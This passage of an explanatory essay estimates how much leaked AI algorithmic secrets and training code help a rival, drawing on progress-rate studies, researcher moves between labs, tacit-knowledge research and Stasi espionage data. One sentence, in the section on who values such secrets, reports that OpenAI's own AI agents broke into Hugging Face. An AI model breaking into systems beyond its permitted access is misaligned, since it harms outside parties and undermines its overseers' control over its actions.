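The three months are an estimate of how long the average developer would take to find savings of that size, and this rival might be faster or slower. The $115 million depends on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the same technique would save about $400 million on a comparable run a year later, if the rival hadn't found it by then.

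### Newer estimates of the pace of progress

The eight-month figure covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, but people still rely on research from that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range, an improvement of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a different method, removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the falling price of using open models, and gets a similar figure of about three times a year. Amodei's figure in March 2025 was about four times a year.

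Newer work on training mostly gives faster rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability, C, depends on its training computation, F, in this way:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much ability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama generations, because models in one generation share a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The range for this factor is 1 to 50, because the three Llama generations gave very different values of k.

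In his February 2026 essay, Ho went further and guessed about tenfold a year once post-training is included. He gave an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50 times, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy."

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It tracks the cheapest model so far to match each level of ability that earlier models reached. This rate probably includes a lot of distillation, so it is a better guide to how fast followers catch up than to how fast leaders find new methods.

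Controlled experiments give slower rates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues could account for about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han estimated 1.57 times a year for 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year, trained small models on the combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Both teams worked at a tiny fraction of a leading developer's scale and left out post-training, so they probably missed a good part of the recent gains.

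| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Months of progress that a multiplier of 1.3 equals |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small experiments | 1.57 times | 7.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 4.2 |
| Eight-month halving, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 3.0 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2.9 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 2.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1.4 |
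| MIRI, highest estimate | 60 times | 0.8 |

For a leading developer in 2026, the estimates of six and ten times a year seem the most relevant, because they include at least some post-training and recent models. At those rates, the stolen technique is worth six to eight weeks of progress instead of three months. The estimates are uncertain enough that the older figure could still be right.

A faster pace shortens the time a single technique stays valuable, but it makes a complete and current codebase more valuable. Suppose the owner's methods are six months ahead of the rival's. At the older pace, copying everything could cut the rival's computation by a factor of 1.7, saving about $200 million on a $500 million run. At a pace of ten times a year, the factor is 3.2 and the saving about $340 million. In either case the rival gains no more than six months, unless it has good methods of its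 own that the owner lacks.

But some of that lead would not be in the code. Patel and Han found that better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12 over six years, while better model recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7. Ho also thinks that most of the recent progress may come from data. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, like the one Li and colleagues built, so a competitor could rebuild them from the selection rules alone. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for very large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything useful.

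### Changing the assumptions

The example assumed that the technique was new to the rival, worked just as well for it and cost nothing to adopt. The table relaxes these assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Saving on a $500 million run |
|---|---|
| The technique is new to the rival and works in full | $115 million |
| The rival already uses it | Nothing |
| The rival starts one run a year and would have found the technique three months later | $115 million if the run starts in those three months, otherwise nothing; about $29 million on average |
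| The technique overlaps with the rival's own methods | About $80 million |
| Adapting and testing it costs $25 million | About $90 million |
| The rival has an even chance of already using it, and if it doesn't, the overlap and the testing cost both apply | About $28 million on average |

The figure for overlap comes from experiments in which Gundlach and colleagues combined all the improvements they had tested separately. They expected a multiplier of 21.7 and got 7.9, so about two thirds of the gain survived on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han's results are similar. Their multipliers of 12 for data and 3.7 for model recipes would give 44 when multiplied, but the two together gave only about 15. If two thirds of the gain from the stolen technique survives, its multiplier drops from 1.3 to about 1.19. Both experiments used small models, so the overlap at full scale could be larger or smaller.

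The same arithmetic can make a leak look more valuable, because a thief who takes a whole repository gets many techniques. Ten techniques with multipliers of only 1.1 each would multiply to 2.6. If two thirds of that survives the overlap, the combined multiplier is about 1.9 and the rival saves about $235 million, even though no single technique would justify stealing a codebase. This is probably the best argument that a current training codebase is worth more than any one famous trick, but it assumes the rival finds all ten and makes them work together.

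### How soon rivals find the same thing

Rivals seem to rediscover each other's insights often, which makes a leak worth less. ByteDance's team needed about eight weeks to match DeepSeek's reinforcement learning result in mathematics, and several laboratories followed o1 within months even though OpenAI had explained very little about it. Ho and colleagues found that in late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. That gap equals four or five months of progress, since leading models were improving by 0.55 units a year.

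Amodei described DeepSeek's low costs as an ordinary point on a falling cost curve, but said he was worried because a Chinese company had produced the same kind of engineering innovations as the American leaders. If DeepSeek did that by itself, competitors can find many valuable techniques without stealing them.

But similar scores don't prove that companies know the same things. Two developers could score the same because each has private techniques that the other lacks, and then a leak would put the recipient ahead. Rediscovery also looks more common than it is, because outsiders hear about a technique only when somebody publishes it or copies it in public, and so they miss those that one company has kept to itself. The objection is therefore stronger for ideas that outsiders can see in a finished model, such as long reasoning, than for the detailed settings of a pretraining run.

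### Finding the lines that matter

Dean's 10 kilobytes are the most useful text from a month of work, and the hard part for someone who stole a repository would be working out which of its ideas mattered most. For example, a configuration file would have given the number of weights and the number of training tokens, but a reader who didn't already suspect that their ratio mattered could easily have missed the Chinchilla rule.

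Testing every unusual setting is expensive, and small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues argue that some of the biggest improvements, by contrast, look modest in small runs, so a developer could miss them unless it commits a lot of computation.

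This is also a reason the code could be valuable, since a company's production settings have already passed its own large tests. A close rival could have AI agents list where those settings differ from its own, but it would still have to pay for large runs to find out which of them help its own models. An employee or a chat message could immediately identify the line of code that matters, so a small amount of inside information could be worth more than a large amount of code.

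A developer with less computing power also gains less from the same secret. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with the size of the run. From their data, Epoch AI puts that advantage at a factor of 6.3 for a run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 for a run thirty times as large. A stolen technique of this kind may therefore help a developer that is short of chips less than the owner's measurements suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that many optimizations also fit only one hardware setup and one model size.

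### Who puts the value high

Most people who put a high value on algorithmic secrets have an interest in that claim being accepted. Amodei made his remark while listing what he wanted from the American government, including help against industrial espionage and strict limits on chip exports. Dean was writing for a scenario in which theft by China is a turning point. These interests are a reason to want supporting evidence, but they don't make the claim wrong. Amodei runs a company that measures compute multipliers all the time, and few people without such a job could know what they are.

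Companies' behavior is some check on their claims about what their secrets are worth. OpenAI's staff had complained for years that too many people could see sensitive work, according to the five people who spoke to Reuters. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." A company that believed each leaked secret would cost it $100 million would probably have restricted access much sooner. OpenAI eventually moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, after the Hacktron incident and another in which its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

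That delay suggests that companies think they gain more from letting their researchers share ideas freely than they lose through leaks. The delay is weaker evidence of how much a leak helps the recipient, because the company doesn't bear all of the harm. If a foreign government's laboratory used a stolen technique, the American government might be very concerned even if the company lost few customers.

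Developers could provide much better evidence without revealing their current techniques. For techniques that competitors have since published, a company could say when it found each one, what multiplier it measured at full scale and how long it had the technique to itself. A few dozen such entries would show whether Amodei's $100 million secrets are common and how many months they usually stay secret.

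## Researchers who changed companies: the knowledge without the code

Researchers who change companies keep their skills and their memory of what worked, but they must leave the code behind. The lawsuits over xAI's engineers show the legal risk of taking it. Some researchers have gone on to build models at new companies, which is the reverse of a leak, where a competitor gets the code without the people who wrote it. If they could quickly rebuild a good system without the old code, having that code would have saved them at most the time they spent rebuilding.

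Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) wrote in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that ways to save computation were now spreading mainly through employees who switch companies, because leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details. They made this claim in a footnote and didn't measure it.

### Yi Tay's move from Google to Reka

Yi Tay co-led PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, according to Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*. He then co-founded Reka, a startup that trains models to handle text, images and video. Tay's *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* describes working without Google's machines, tools and code. Willison (2024), discussing that account in *7th March 2024*, noted that Google had provided Tay's clusters, but at Reka he had to bargain for them with many vendors.

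The hardware surprised Tay most. Reka leased several clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of chips, and the same model of Nvidia GPU could be passable from one provider and unusable from another. The worst clusters failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty GPUs. Others kept running but had such slow storage that saving a checkpoint could time out. Some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints. At Google, Tay had once accidentally left a 20-billion-weight model training for a month, and the job never failed. He suspected that this reliability was due more to Google's hardware team than to its chips.

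Reka therefore wrote its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system. Google's internal versions would probably have been little help, since they were designed for data centers where any machine can reach any file, and Reka was renting scattered clusters. Tay also found that some providers required their own software layer, so the team had to spend extra time adapting its own code before it could run anything.

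Tay's choice of training code is a small but direct test of the lock-in view. His favorite codebases, T5X and Mesh TensorFlow, came from Google. He knew them well, and because Google had published both, Reka could have used them without legal risk. The company chose PyTorch instead, because Google's programs had less support outside Google, were partly out of date, and were hard to use for colleagues who had never worked there. Even with an expert on staff, Reka found Google's code less useful than ordinary public software. But these were older public programs, and Google's current internal code might have tempted him more.

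Tay also thought the code he found outside was much worse than Google's. He had to write a converter for some of it just to change how a model was split among GPUs. Good internal code evidently saves time for people whose machines it fits.

The knowledge Tay and his colleagues brought helped most in choosing settings. A large laboratory tests many settings on small models, keeps the best ones and repeats the process at each larger size. Reka didn't have the resources for that, so it changed many things at once and relied on instinct. It needed very few short test runs to find good recipes for models with 7 billion and 21 billion weights. Tay says this was because experience had already ruled out most of the options. That experience lowered C₀, the computation Reka needed without anybody's code. A stolen configuration file might have narrowed the search too, but its settings would have suited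 another company's data and machines. Tay warns that such differences can change the results even for people who have trained very good models before.

He wrote that Reka had matched GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro in less than a year. The company's technical report, *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024), gives its largest model a score of 83.2% on MMLU and reports that people rated the model's conversations about images above those of all Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Reka chose and reported these comparisons. GPT-3.5 had been in ChatGPT since November 2022, so Reka first caught up with a level that OpenAI had passed long before. Founders whose models turned out badly are also less likely to write about how they built them.

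Tay went back to Google after about a year and a half. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, he listed PyTorch, GPUs and other outside infrastructure among the things he had learned, so Google also gained some knowledge of how other companies work.

### Other companies that former insiders founded

The times in the table run from a company's founding to its first model that could compete with established ones.

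| Company | Where founders had worked | Model | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 months |
| Reka | Google, among others | Models at GPT-3.5's level, by early 2024 | Under a year, by Tay's account |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 months |
| Reflection AI | DeepMind | Beam, October 2026 | Two to three years |

Mistral is the clearest case of researchers starting quickly at a new company. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had helped develop the Chinchilla rule at DeepMind, and the other two had helped build the first Llama at Meta. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion weights and beat Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on every test Mistral reported. The model's paper lists 18 authors. Mistral said it took three months to assemble its team,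 rebuild its training software and data pipeline from scratch, and develop the model.

That limits how much time the founders' old code could have saved them. Even if Meta had handed over everything, Mistral could have gained at most about three months, and it would still have had to hire people, adapt the code to its own cluster and train the model. EleutherAI's volunteers had needed 14 months to get from an empty repository to GPT-NeoX-20B. Mistral was faster partly because it had better public software and a paid team. The three-month limit applies only to a small model built by people who already knew how to do the work. Code for a run on tens of thousands of GPUs would take longer to rebuild.

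Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Her team included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nova empresa da 'mãe do ChatGPT' lança primeiro modelo de IA; conheça*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion weights that uses 41 billion at a time. By then the company had about 200 employees, and two of its co-founders had returned to OpenAI in January, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, even among open ones.

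The company behind Inkling said it had drawn on DeepSeek-V3's architecture and used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in post-training, according to *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫雨, 2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal story. Its founders had helped run OpenAI, but they started from a competitor's published design. This supports the view that model definitions are public knowledge, although the founders also had a legal reason to avoid anything that looked like OpenAI's own design.

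Reflection AI took longer still. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded it in 2024. Its first open-weight model, Beam, has 501 billion weights, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. The company had raised $2 billion the year before Beam's release. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* places Beam a little behind the best Chinese models.

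The later companies had much more money than Mistral did at the start but still took longer. Their models were far larger, and they had to reach a higher level. They also spent time on other work, such as the tool for customizing models that Thinking Machines sold before it released a model of its own. Founding dates are therefore a poor guide to how much each team knew, but they do show that experienced, well-funded teams now need well over a year to get close to the leaders. Nobody knows how much of that time a copy of their old employer's code would have saved.

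### What Meta offered for people

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new laboratory and tried to recruit researchers for it from its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers of that size. The New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old researcher.

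These sums resemble Amodei's figure of $100 million for a secret a few lines long, but they don't confirm it. Meta couldn't lawfully buy OpenAI's secrets, so it was paying for several years of somebody's work, and perhaps also to keep that person from working for a rival. If the offers show that any particular knowledge is valuable, it is knowing what to try next and how to recognize when a run is going wrong, and a copy of the code provides little of that knowledge.

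Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, about nine months after it started the laboratory. In late 2026 the strongest public models still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is weak evidence that the recruits' knowledge is worth less than Meta paid, because Meta might have fallen further behind without them. A better result would also have been hard to interpret, since Meta was spending enormous sums on chips too. The recruits came from several companies with different methods and needed time to learn to work together. They also arrived without their former employers' code, data or clusters, so the lock-in view would predict a slow start.

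### Naur's argument that a program is what its builders understand

An argument for the lock-in view long predates language models. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory. Someone who has it can explain how each part of a program relates to the job it does, say why that part is the way it is, and judge how best to change it when the job changes.

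His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The programmers who wrote it helped another group extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group got the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers spotted these at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Years later, other programmers had taken over without that help. The original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

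Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed it and found its faults had worked on it for years and needed little besides the annotated code. Customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance but regularly ran into problems that the experienced group could easily solve.

Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up. He thought it strictly impossible to rebuild that understanding from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. He thought this would probably cost no more and might cost less. If he was right, a rival with only a stolen codebase could not recover the understanding of the team that wrote it.

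Naur relied on two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew. The compiler extension also worked, and the damage from the poor additions built up over about ten years, which may not matter to a thief. Naur's argument is about changing a large program well, so it applies to a recovery system that a rival wants to move to a different cluster. It applies much less to a learning rate or a data rule, which a rival can read and try in its own program without understanding the rest of the code.

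AI agents also weaken the argument. Sigrid Jin rewrote Claude Code's core in one night without help from Anthropic. Naur recommended replacing the old program with a new one, and Jin partly did that, but having the old code made the work faster. Jin reproduced only part of the program, and it is too early to know whether the rewrite can be maintained through years of changes.

### Collins and the lasers that wouldn't work

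The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar in physics. In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure, and other groups tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later members of five in North America. None of them had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when those included internal reports, and several had tried and failed.

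The laboratories that succeeded had learned from someone who already had a working laser. Collins diagrammed 12 links through which the knowledge had passed. Four were long-term moves of people, and the rest were visits and telephone calls. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

The missing details were often ones that nobody thought worth writing down, such as the length of a wire. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, a person working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire from it to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a frame to hold the component close to the electrode. Written details could also mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the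 shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that they had to be very precise. One group found them impossible to make, but another built a working laser with electrodes shaped roughly with a file, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

Collins didn't claim that nobody could ever build the laser from published sources, since a group might reinvent it. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. Secrecy also explains part of the difficulty, because some scientists deliberately published too little for others to copy their work. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a longer delay. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals, and Collins attributes at least some of that time to tacit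 knowledge.

Unlike a journal article, a leaked codebase has to record every setting that a computer needs. GPT-NeoX-20B's configuration file, for example, gives the correct learning rate, which is the equivalent of the wire's exact length. But the code may not show that the setting matters. The comparison with lasers is closest for the documents Ding took from Google, which described machines, and for knowledge of how a large cluster behaves when parts fail. DeepSeek's work on R1 is a partial exception to Collins's finding, since other teams reproduced some of it from a published report that left out most of the settings. Those teams already knew how to train models and could test a guess within days.

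### What East Germany gained from stolen information

Cold War records suggest that some useful knowledge can be stolen in documents, without hiring the people who have it. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to measure what the information was worth between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return at about 10 billion euros a year.

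Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is an industry's output, K its capital, L its workforce and A its total factor productivity. A working-paper version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), sets out the method. The two economists used the Stasi's keywords to assign 151,627 items to 16 industries. They then tested whether industries that received more information, relative to their output, closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years. They controlled for patents, the initial gap, lasting differences between industries, and differences between years.

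The Stasi may have sent spies where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate based only on informants who were already active in 1970, and another based on what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also checked 18 other countries that had no access to the information, and the spying didn't appear to help them catch up with West Germany.

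The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. In the study's 2017 version, the average West German industry was 189% more productive than its East German counterpart in 1989, and the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying. East Germany's relative productivity would therefore have been only about 2% lower, compared with 13.3% in the published study.

Most of what the Stasi collected seems to have been useless. Its evaluators graded some of the items and called only 2.8% of those very valuable. In the 2017 estimates, these items had by far the largest effect, while the middle grades, which covered most of the material, had no clear effect. Oddly, items with low grades also seemed to help, which suggests that the grades were only a rough guide. Still, a few good items among thousands of poor ones is what we would expect if the portable-insight view is right.

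The gains also depended on how advanced the recipient already was. The 2017 estimate of the effect was about 12 times as large in industries where East Germany was already close to the West as in those where it was furthest behind. In the industries furthest behind, the estimate was not clearly different from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received. Collins's findings on lasers fit this explanation, since laboratories with more relevant experience needed fewer visits.

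### How far the result applies to software

"Software" was the eighth most common keyword in the Stasi's database, and about two thirds of the items assigned to an industry concerned computers and electronics. But the study measures whole industries, so it can't show how much of the gain came from stolen code and how much from stolen chip designs, samples or chemical processes. Leaving out computers and electronics changed the main estimate very little.

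According to the 2017 estimates, productivity in East German electronics would have been more than a fifth lower without the spying. Even with it, the industry had only about a fifth of West Germany's productivity in 1989.

Unlike a one-time leak of training code, the Stasi's program kept informants in place for years, many of them engineers, and let companies ask for what they needed. In 1986 the optics manufacturer Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and several informants delivered material in response over the next two years. This is closer to having a continuing source inside a laboratory than to copying its repository once. Western export controls also cut East Germany off from much of the trade through which technology normally spreads, and its closed border, with the Berlin Wall from 1961, kept most people from moving between East and West.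 A state-backed AI project that can't hire from the leading companies is in a similar position. A close commercial rival can hire from them, so the study probably overstates what such a rival would gain from old information, though its engineers would be well placed to use anything new.

But industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, which Glitz and Meyersson take as a sign that espionage replaced some of East Germany's own research. In a *Science* article that OODA Loop quotes, Meyersson called spying "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. In the same article, the historian Kristie Macrakis, who has studied the Stasi's databases for more than a decade, said that early successes such as copying an IBM mainframe were followed by a fiasco in advanced computing. According to an extract in Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off*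 (2017), she wanted researchers to study next how individual firms had used the stolen technology. Such a study could show whether a firm needed people who already understood the technology, which industry averages can't.
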